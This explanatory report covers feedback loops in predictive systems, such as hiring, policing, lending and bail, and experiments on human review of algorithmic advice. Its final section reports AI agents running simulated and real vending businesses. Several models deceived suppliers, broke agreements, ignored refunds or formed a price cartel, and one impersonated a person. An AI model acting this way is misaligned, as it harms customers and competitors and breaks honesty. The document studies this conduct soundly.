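Suppose an employer hires the 100 highest-scoring of 1,000 applicants, and 80 of them do well. That success rate doesn't show how the other 900 would have done. If the software overrates one type of applicant, the employer will hire some of them, see them struggle and be able to correct the next version. If it underrates another type so badly that the employer never hires them, the employer will get no evidence of the mistake. Retraining is therefore better at correcting scores that are too high than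 scores that are too low.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital might refuse ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital's records would not show the improvement, because none of those patients would have received the treatment.

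*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* explains that learning can stop even when the prediction does not change the outcome. Doctors may withdraw treatment from two patients predicted to die, one who would have died anyway and one whom treatment would have saved. Both die, so both predictions are recorded as correct.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This is a partial remedy because it leaves less data to learn from and cannot supply outcomes that nobody recorded. A more direct remedy is to select some cases at random, whatever their score, as the DWP does with low-risk requests for advances. An employer could also hire a few low-scoring applicants at random, but a court would find it much harder to justify releasing prisoners that way.

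### An urn model of police patrols

Predictive policing software uses crime records to recommend where officers should patrol. Officers then find crimes where they patrol, and those crimes enter the records. Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this loop in 2016 for drug offences in Oakland, California, using the algorithm behind PredPol, a widely used commercial program. In the simulation, the algorithm kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true rate of drug use. Ensign and colleagues use a model of two areas and one officer to explain why.

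1. An urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B, which represent the crimes on record in each.
2. Each day the police draw a ball at random, send the officer to the matching area and put the ball back.
3. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that area's true crime rate.
4. If the officer finds one, the police add a ball of the same colour. The other area adds nothing, because nobody was there to look.

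Suppose first that the areas have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The share of patrols going to A then settles at a random level, with every level between 0% and 100% equally likely. The police never learn that the areas have the same crime rate, because chance in the early draws determines where they patrol.

Suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. While the urn holds equal numbers of A and B balls, B receives 11 of every 21 new balls on average, or 52.4%. B then becomes more likely to get the next patrol, which raises its share of new balls again. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually receives all the patrols, although its crime rate is only a tenth higher.

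The proof concerns the very long run. B's count grows roughly as A's count to the power 1.1, so police who started with equal records would have to discover billions of crimes before B received 90% of patrols. The shift happens faster when the areas differ more or when old records are dropped sooner. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation with figures for two Oakland areas, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Over 1,000 days, one area's share of patrols moved towards 100%, although estimated drug use justified only 56.7%.

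Reports from the public weaken the loop, because people can report crimes regardless of where officers are patrolling. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and the rates are again 10% and 11%, the formula in the paper gives B 53.6% of patrols, while its share of crime would justify 52.4%. The runaway result therefore depends heavily on what share of the recorded crimes officers discovered themselves. In simulations by Ensign and colleagues, however, the PredPol algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback when many of the incidents were reported by the public.

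The correction is to discard discovered crimes from the data more often where patrols are more frequent. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police drop 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. If crime rates are equal, the same number of crimes remains from each, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. Survey statisticians likewise give less weight to people they were more likely to sample. In the simulations, the correction brought patrols close to the correct shares.

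The correction assumes that officers find crimes, and the public reports them, in proportion to how many occur. It can't repair records biased for other reasons, such as officers searching one group more often than another. An article published by the American Mathematical Society makes a similar objection to adjusting the algorithm and quotes Lum and Isaac's remark that such software is "predicting future policing, not future crime."

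### What happened on the streets

Early results from police forces looked good. After Atlanta tried PredPol in two zones in 2013, crime fell by 8% and 9% in those zones and rose elsewhere, and the police extended the software to the whole city, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. More rigorous tests showed smaller effects, and a randomised evaluation of another model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

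Between November 2011 and January 2013, a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions tested the algorithm behind PredPol. Each day, officers received a map with twenty boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. The trial randomly assigned each day to boxes chosen by the software or by a human analyst, and the officers did not know which they had. At average patrol times, crime fell by 7.4% with the software and 3.5% with the analysts, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the software did better. The R Street Institute notes that several of the researchers who reported the crime results in 2015 had a financial stake in PredPol.

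Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when software chose the patrol boxes and days when analysts did. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the software's boxes as in the analysts', but the software's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same for both in two divisions and lower for the software in the third, at 8.5% against 14.9% for the analysts.

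This is good evidence that the software did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did, but much weaker evidence against a feedback loop. The software used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, not arrests, and the urn model also predicts less distortion when the public supplies the records. If the police had trained it on arrests, the doubling of arrests inside its boxes could have started a loop. The trial also switched between software and analysts from day to day in the same divisions, so a slowly growing distortion in the records could have affected both. The trial could not detect a bias that software and analysts shared, and Brantingham and colleagues had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

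*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) later measured the effect of the patrols themselves. On 20 November 2019, police in a large American jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes PredPol used to predict its boxes. The software kept calculating the old boxes without showing them to officers, so the study could compare boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar boxes that they were not. Telling officers to patrol the boxes reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 boxes, with no sign that the crime had moved to nearby areas.

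But racial disparities in arrests grew. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, and arrests of Black people did not fall in proportion. There was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose and that police arrested more Black people in them. The Los Angeles result is compatible with these findings because that trial compared two ways of choosing where to patrol, while Jabri compared being on the map with being off it.

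Jabri's results suggest that patrols reduce serious crime, whereas in the urn model they never prevent a crime. Software trained on serious crime would therefore tend to lower its own prediction for a patrolled box and send officers elsewhere. Traffic incidents appeared to rise where officers patrolled, so software trained on those could keep sending officers back. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes go into the predictions.

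### Gaming, and the Lucas critique

People may also respond to a system by changing the data it uses to judge them. Perdomo and colleagues simulate a bank whose loan applicants know how its model works. Each applicant can alter some records, such as the number of open credit lines, and weighs the benefit of a lower risk score against the difficulty of the change. Under the simulation's assumptions about that difficulty, applicants alter each of these records in proportion to the weight the model gives it, but their chance of repaying the loan stays the same.

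This can produce an early gain followed by decay. The bank trains its first model on records that nobody yet had a reason to alter, so the model can work well until applicants learn what raises their scores. The damage then depends on who can change their records. In the simulation, every applicant makes the same adjustment, which makes everybody look safer but leaves their ranking unchanged. If some applicants could alter their records more easily than others, the ranking would change too, and the bank would start lending to those best at gaming the model. Not every response is gaming, since an applicant who pays off debts to improve a score may really become less likely to default.

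The American economist Robert Lucas described the general problem in 1976. He argued that a relationship estimated under one policy is an unreliable guide to the effects of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. For example, past data might show low unemployment in years of high inflation. If a government then raised inflation to create jobs, workers and companies would come to expect the higher inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs would disappear.

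In Perdomo and colleagues' notation, data gathered under the old θ do not show what D(θ) will be under the new one. Lucas wanted economists to model how people form expectations and make choices, so that they could predict how people would respond to a change. An institution that relies on retraining adjusts its model only after people respond, which exposes some of them to each mistake.

### When part of the outcome does not depend on the model

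The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues guarantees convergence only when a model's influence is small enough. In July 2026, Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, extended the result to strong influence. The new assumption is that part of the outcome, the stable signal, does not depend on the model. In the simplest version,

average outcome = *s* + *k* × prediction,

where *s* is the stable signal and *k* is the strength of the model's influence. The bank fits this description, with *s* at 10% and *k* at 0.5. When *k* is between 0 and 1, ordinary retraining converges to *s*/(1 − *k*), which is 20% for the bank.

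When *k* is 1 or more, Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions, a technique called regularisation. A penalty of strength δ greater than *k* − 1 makes retraining converge to *s*/(1 + δ − *k*). If *k* were 1.2, the bank's predictions would keep rising without a penalty, but with δ at 2.4 they would settle at 4.5%. That is far below the actual default rate, which would be 15.5%. The penalty still preserves the ranking, because borrowers with a larger *s* receive higher predictions.

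If only the ranking matters, an institution can instead rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the ranking then converges to the stable signal's ranking, however strong the positive influence. For example, if clicks on a website depend 90% on where it displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, retraining with this rescaling eventually ranks items by quality. Convergence can be slow. At the guaranteed rate, the error in this example shrinks by a tenth each round, so removing 90% of it takes 22 rounds, or 22 years for an agency that retrains annually.

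This shows that strong feedback need not hide real differences between cases. It does not show that the system is harmless, since the bank's retraining converges and still doubles the default rate. Ordinary retraining also may not always preserve the ranking when predictions affect some people more than others. Suppose two groups would each have a default rate of 10% without the system, but *k* is 0.5 for one and 0.2 for the other. Retraining converges to 20% for the first group and 12.5% for the second. Both predictions are accurate, and the bank would conclude that the first group was riskier to begin with.

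Hardt's proofs also assume that the data continue to include every type of case. That assumption fails when an employer never hires a certain type of applicant, or when a police force relies on what its officers find but stops patrolling an area. The result therefore does not solve the most severe form of the selective labels problem.

A bank that kept its old models could detect the hidden harm without having to stop using its predictions. The first three models predicted 10%, 15% and 17.5%. Dividing the second increase by the first (2.5 by 5) gives *k* = 0.5, and subtracting 0.5 × 10% from 15% gives *s* = 10%. Together, these values show that the bank's predictions were doubling the default rate. This method works only if *s* and *k* stay the same between rounds, so a recession could make the calculation wrong.

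Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose an experiment to distinguish changes caused by a model's predictions from other changes in the data. For some cases, the operator replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern and reverses the pattern at regular intervals. If the mix of incoming cases changes in step with the reversals, the predictions are probably responsible. In simulations, the method falsely detected influence in up to 20% of runs where the predictions had none. It also requires an institution to knowingly give some people arbitrary predictions, which would be much harder to defend for loans or bail than for video recommendations.

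## Experiments on people who use or supervise algorithmic advice

When people worry that software is faulty, institutions often reply that a person makes the final decision. The DWP's staff review requests for advances without seeing the model's score, but in most systems that researchers have tested, reviewers see the recommendation and can accept or override it. The value of human review in those systems depends on how well reviewers can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

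### When overriding makes decisions worse

Suppose a decision aid is right in 70% of cases and a person working alone is right in 60%. If the person overrides the aid in a random half of cases, the final decisions are right in 65% of cases (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 60%), which is better than the person alone but worse than the aid alone. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, start from the same two figures but get 55%, because they assume that considering and rejecting advice uses up time, which cuts the person's accuracy on the rejected cases to 40%.

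This example ignores the lost time and assumes that the person accepts 70% of correct recommendations but only 30% of incorrect ones. In 1,000 cases, the person accepts 490 correct recommendations and rejects 210 correct and 210 incorrect ones. The person decides 60% of those 420 cases correctly, which adds 252. The total is 742, or 74%, compared with 70% for the aid alone and 60% for the person alone.

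Let *p* be the aid's accuracy and *u* the person's, and let the person reject a share *w* of wrong recommendations and a share *c* of correct ones. Review fixes (1 − *p*)*wu* of all cases and spoils *pc*(1 − *u*), so it raises accuracy only if

*w*/*c* > *p*(1 − *u*) / ((1 − *p*)*u*).

In the example, the person must be at least 1.6 times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice. If the aid's accuracy rises to 95%, the required ratio rises to 12.7. A reviewer who rejected 60% of that aid's errors and 10% of its correct answers would fix 180 errors and introduce 380 in 10,000 cases, lowering accuracy from 95% to 93%. That could still be worthwhile if the errors fixed were much more serious than those introduced.

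The formula also assumes that the person is as likely to be right when the aid is wrong as when the aid is right. If instead the aid is right in every case where the person would have been right, the 74% falls to 67%, below the aid's own 70%. A reviewer can't correct the software without knowledge that it lacks. Lehner and colleagues therefore question the then-popular idea of designing aids to imitate human experts.

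### People and software compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments tested people alone, an AI system alone, and both together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI system's output.

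People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the software, the combination beat both, by 0.46 on average. When the software was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One team used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate software for several tasks, two of which show the contrast:

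| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. An office that compared its staff's results on the hotel-review task before and after they received the software would report a gain of 14 percentage points. It would have to test the software alone to discover that staff review of its output had lowered the score by 4 points.

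Few studies also test the AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's October 2026 update in *AutoAnalysis* covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, and only 171 of those results included the AI alone. The pattern was much the same, with people using AI showing a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. They say those checks were too small to establish how accurate the extraction was.

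Comparing people who use software with the better of people alone and software alone is also a demanding test. An institution may not know in advance whether its staff or its software is better, and picking the better of two measured results slightly favours whichever was lucky. The law rules out using software alone for some decisions, and for those the gain over people alone is more useful to know.

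### Which recommendations people follow

The pooled figures don't show how often people accept a wrong recommendation. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half received sound advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the errors, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The trial had no group without advice, so it doesn't show whether these physicians would have done better with none.

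People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the American public with US Army cadets at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets' resistance to bad advice did not seem to make them readier to accept good advice. Training that only teaches staff to distrust software could therefore lower their accuracy.

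Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the first of three Dutch experiments, 605 participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In the second, with 904 participants, people were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

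The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to discrimination. All three experiments tested whether people trust algorithms more than experts, so a person who trusts both too much would show no automation bias.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Such officers might catch an error that conflicts with their experience, but they would be much less likely to catch one that matches their intuition.

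Evidence from real work is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studies an American child welfare hotline where a technical fault made the software display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, they had the caller's account and the family's records.

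### Risk scores given to judges

The Public Safety Assessment is a score that American courts use before trial. It uses a defendant's record to estimate the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Kosuke Imai and colleagues report an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly selected the cases in which the judge would see the score.

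Providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. A later analysis of the trial found that the score did not make decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that following the score alone would have made them less accurate. The judge therefore outperformed the software but had no measurable gain from it, although Vaccaro and colleagues found gains on average in such cases. The trial involved only one judge, so it can't show how others would respond.

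A newer trial in Utah uses the same instrument. *Triage Score* (2026) develops a method for comparing decisions made by judges alone, by judges with the score, and by the score alone. It also notes that "release" in such studies means a decision not to require cash bail in the current case, so a defendant may stay in jail for other reasons. A tool can therefore change judges' decisions without changing the number of people in jail.

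### Kentucky after the tool became mandatory

Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, used records of more than one million criminal cases to follow the results of a 2011 Kentucky law over several years. The law required judges, who already had access to risk scores, to consider them in every bail decision. It also made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, though judges could still override the default.

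At first, judges required cash bail less often, but the share of defendants who left jail before trial rose only slightly. Both changes then faded as judges returned to their previous habits. If judges had followed the recommendations in every case, the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018).

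The extra releases also led to more missed court appearances and more crime before trial. After allowing for different trends across the state, Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention. Whether the first months count as a success therefore depends on how one weighs time in jail against missed hearings and new offences.

This is a gain followed by decay in how a tool is used, which can happen without the tool becoming less accurate. An evaluator six months in would have found judges setting bail differently and could reasonably have credited the law. A few years later, an evaluator would have found much less change. Stevenson's study can't show that the scores caused every change, because it is not a randomised trial and the law contained other criminal justice reforms. Its strength is that it covers a whole state for long enough to show the early change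 fading.

The economist Albright used Kentucky's records from 2011 to 2013 to separate the effect of recommendations from the effect of predictions. Judges received the same predictions while the recommendations changed, and the recommendations alone affected their decisions. Albright's explanation is that a lenient recommendation protects a judge's reputation if the defendant is later arrested for something serious.

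Interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts also suggest that they used risk scores strategically to handle competing pressures from their institutions, as well as for information (Esthappan, 2025, *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*). If judges use a score partly to protect themselves or justify their decisions, they may use it less when those pressures change, however well it predicts.

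### A child protection trial with clearer benefits

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Software gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. From November 2020 to March 2022, the trial randomly assigned households, with 4,681 children in total, to have their scores shown to the teams or hidden. Workers did not have to consult the score, but their notes show they did in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

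The researchers measured harm from hospital records, which child protection staff do not control, and combined six kinds of visit, including injuries and emergencies, into one index. Access to the score reduced the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from 0.17 to about 0.13 per child, though this estimate was less certain (p = 0.068). The share of children with extreme levels of harm fell by 60%, but the researchers had not planned to test this outcome.

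Other details of the trial make a real benefit more plausible. For 11% of the children assigned to have scores shown, workers tried to view a score during a temporary outage, and those children fared about as well as the comparison group. Total hospital use did not fall significantly, so families do not seem to have stopped seeking care. But all the evidence comes from one county, and the researchers chose the six measures in advance without specifying how they would combine them.

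With the software, workers investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health. They did not carry out more investigations overall or investigate more of the children with high scores, so the software did not help by getting workers to follow it. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved workers effort in looking up a family's history and directed their attention to what had changed.

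It probably mattered that the workers and the model had different information. The model relied mainly on past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation, which workers heard read aloud before they saw the score. Before the trial, workers practised on examples in which the score alone would mislead them. For example, a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, although state law required an investigation. Reviewers who have information that the software lacks are much more likely to be right when it is wrong, and by Lehner and colleagues' calculations, this is the condition for useful review.

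Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if decisions had been based on the score alone. They conclude that workers with the score probably prevented more harm and treated groups more equally than the score alone would have. This estimate is weaker evidence than the trial's main result because legal and practical constraints ruled out including a group of children whose cases were decided by software.

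Among children with below-median scores, workers without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. With the tool, they investigated both groups at similar rates. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of the change is very uncertain. The point estimates also suggest that access to scores narrowed gaps in harm between social groups, but those reductions were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result, which the researchers traced to an error in their use of statistical software.

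The benefits were about the same for children referred in each of the first three quarters of the trial, but none appeared for those referred in the last quarter, possibly because too little time remained to observe hospital visits. Seventeen months is long enough to show that the gain was not a brief novelty effect, but too short to rule out a slow return to old habits like the one in Kentucky.

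### Losing skill, or never gaining it

Even an aid that improves decisions can leave an institution worse prepared to work without it. Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, tested this in an online experiment with 291 people in Britain. Participants chose between two investments using tips from four fictitious experts, whose reliability followed a hidden pattern. They completed twelve sets of five decisions and learned the right answer after each one. For the first six sets, about half the participants also saw a machine-learning prediction that was right about 85% of the time. The researchers then removed the prediction without warning.

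| Share of best choices | With the aid at first | Never had the aid |
|---|---|---|
| First six sets | 71.7% | 60.2% |
| Last six sets | 61.9% | 65.1% |

While they had the aid, people followed it more and more but did not get better at noticing its mistakes. If anything, they became less likely to override a wrong prediction. They would have scored about 85% by always following the aid, so using their own judgement lowered their score by about 13 points. An observer could not have told from their accuracy in the first stage that they were failing to learn the pattern.

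The damage was modest and largely temporary. After the aid was withdrawn, the gap between the groups was about 5 or 6 percentage points in the first two sets and only 1 point in the last. Across the whole experiment, the people who had started with the aid still made the best choice more often. The participants were new to the task, so the experiment shows a failure to acquire skill rather than a loss of expertise. It is more relevant to newly hired staff, such as the inexperienced employees who worked on the tax authority's national Child Benefit checks, than to experienced staff.

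In a study published in August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the result suggests that regular use of AI can weaken an established skill within months.

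Critics pointed out that the study didn't randomly assign doctors or patients. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have missed adenomas because they were busier. The patients examined without AI in the second period may also have differed from those in the first. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, then compare them on procedures without it. Without such a trial, the Polish figures give hospitals a reason to monitor unaided performance, but they don't establish that AI caused the decline.

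### Whether human review makes bad systems acceptable

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and published an influential criticism of them in 2022. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and often make decisions less fair. He also argued that the policies themselves cause harm. A promise of human review reassures the public and lets an agency adopt software it could not otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the decision.

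Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to show that using an algorithm for the decision was appropriate and that its form of oversight worked in practice. The public could then review and reject the proposal before the agency adopted the software.

The Colorado trial is the best evidence against the first argument, because social workers used a score selectively and children appear to have benefited. The county also met much of Green's own standard by testing its form of oversight in a trial. The trial does not show that review works in an agency whose reviewers have less information, less time or no real power to disagree. Evidence that review sometimes works also does not answer the second argument, which is about agencies that promise review without checking whether it works.

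The claim about legitimacy has less direct evidence. Esthappan suggests the reverse of the effect Green describes: risk scores may lend legitimacy to the judges who use them, and errors in the scores may then undermine that legitimacy. Both effects could occur together, with the judge making the software look accountable and the software making the judge look objective. No experiment discussed here measured whether a promise of human review makes agencies more likely to buy a flawed system or the public more likely to accept one.

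Removing the reviewer would not solve the problem either. Full automation may reduce errors where software is more accurate than people, but somebody must still hear appeals from people the software has judged wrongly. Hearing appeals takes fewer staff than approving every recommendation in a queue, and those staff can spend longer on each case and consider evidence the software never had.

### Review designs that have helped

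Dividing the work looks more promising than having a person check a complete answer. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and software in advance. They showed a small gain over whichever of the two did better alone, but chance could explain it. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results against both comparisons. The researchers call this finding exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

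In the 2024 research, explanations made no significant difference, and neither did telling people how confident the software was. In the 2026 research, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This might be because generative AI can give explanations in ordinary language, but differences between the tasks might also account for the change.

Seeing the software fail early may also help. In the Frankfurt experiment, the 12% of aided participants whose first prediction happened to be wrong overrode later predictions 25.9% of the time, against 20.4% for the others. They did slightly worse than the others while they had the aid, though the difference could be chance. After losing it, they made the best choice 65.4% of the time, against 61.4% for the rest. That comparison involves only about 18 people and was not significant at the usual 5% level, but it fits other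 research on first impressions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that early interactions with a system strongly shape how people use it later, and recommends helping users form accurate expectations of its performance.

Working conditions also affect how people use algorithmic advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased overreliance on software, while having to answer to others for a decision reduced it. In the Colorado trial, teams had to agree unanimously on each case, and the software improved equity more in larger teams. The trial did not randomly vary team size, so the evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the score itself.

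Lehner and colleagues suggest asking people to judge their own competence before they see any advice. They would then work alone on the cases they expect to solve and accept the aid's answer on the rest. If the aid is right 70% of the time, the person is right 60% of the time, and the person correctly predicts their own success or failure in 70% of cases, accuracy reaches 74%. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that the prediction takes no time.

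An institution can test whether its reviewers help by giving them past cases with known answers, some with correct recommendations and some with wrong ones. The share of wrong recommendations they reject is *w* in the formula above, and the share of correct ones they reject is *c*. Their final answers show how many errors they fix. Repeating the test every few months, with some cases that have no recommendation, would also show whether staff were relying more on the software or losing the ability to work without it.

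## Experiments in which AI models run businesses and simulated institutions

In the Colorado trial, social workers made the decisions with advice from software. Since 2025, researchers have also tested language models that make nearly every decision for a small organisation over a long period. The models work as agents, meaning that a program repeatedly prompts the model for its next step, carries out that step (such as sending an email or changing a price) and returns the result. Researchers can run the same model in the same simulated business several times and read everything it did, so these trials can show whether automated management starts well and then fails.

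### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged them $2 a day. The model had to find suppliers, order by email, set prices and instruct a second agent that stocked the machine and collected the cash. Each job was simple, but the length of the run made the task difficult. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens (words or pieces of words), but the model could see only the latest 30,000, plus any notes it looked up. The score was net worth at the end. Backlund and Petersson, who founded the San Francisco company Andon Labs, ran each model five times and had one person try the task once.

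| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of the run) |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

On average, every model stopped making sales before its run ended. The average net worth of o3-mini's businesses rose at first, levelled off and then fell, because the daily fee continued after sales had stopped. Anyone who checked only the early months would have seen a growing business.

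The worst runs failed much sooner. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run never sold anything, and only three of its five runs ended with a higher net worth than they started with. Runs usually failed because the model misread a delivery date. A supplier's email gave the expected day, and the model ordered restocking that morning, although the goods might not arrive until later in the day. Sonnet could have solved the problem by waiting, but it announced that the business had closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In its worst run, o3-mini made the same mistake and later spent about 1,300 messages writing its commands as ordinary sentences, which the program could not carry out.

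A full memory does not explain these breakdowns. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled up, and across models the two dates were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.17). In a separate test of GPT-4o mini, agents that could see more of their history did worse. Models rarely recovered, plausibly because their own mistaken messages stayed in the text they read before each new decision.

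### Newer models over a simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the rankings with an average final balance of $15,515 (± $1,074) over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 (± $2,094). According to the research group Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

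The best models now keep working at a steady rate all year, whereas all the leading models in the original test became much less active after about 120 days. Late breakdown has therefore become rarer in this task, though some of the improvement may come from the better tools for notes and reminders in the new version. Five runs are too few to rule out occasional collapses, because a model that broke down in one run out of eight would still have about an even chance of completing five without trouble.

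A high balance can also hide misconduct, as Goodhart's law suggests. Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Some reports said it reached its record $11,182 in a competition between models, but TechFeed explains that the figure came from the single-business version of the test. In the competition, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000.

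The models' conduct has not improved steadily with each release. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel and directed competitors to expensive suppliers. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview were also deceptive, while Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 moved back towards the earlier conduct. Comparing only balances would rank these models without showing how they made their money. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test that covers several vending sites, makes the related point that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

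### Project Vend: a shop that failed first

In 2025, Anthropic, working with Andon Labs, had its AI model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler.

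The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to customers who pressed for them, and did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. When an employee questioned the 25% staff discount, given that nearly all customers were staff, the model announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days. For one night and the following morning, it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer. It then returned to normal, and Anthropic could not establish what caused the episode.

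The second phase used newer Claude models and gave them better tools. The shopkeeper could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, check suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that these changes largely eliminated loss-making weeks, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was a procedure requiring the model to research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

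Adding a second AI agent as chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic thinks the two shared many blind spots. An AI supervisor, like a human reviewer, is of little use unless it can recognise mistakes that the system it supervises cannot.

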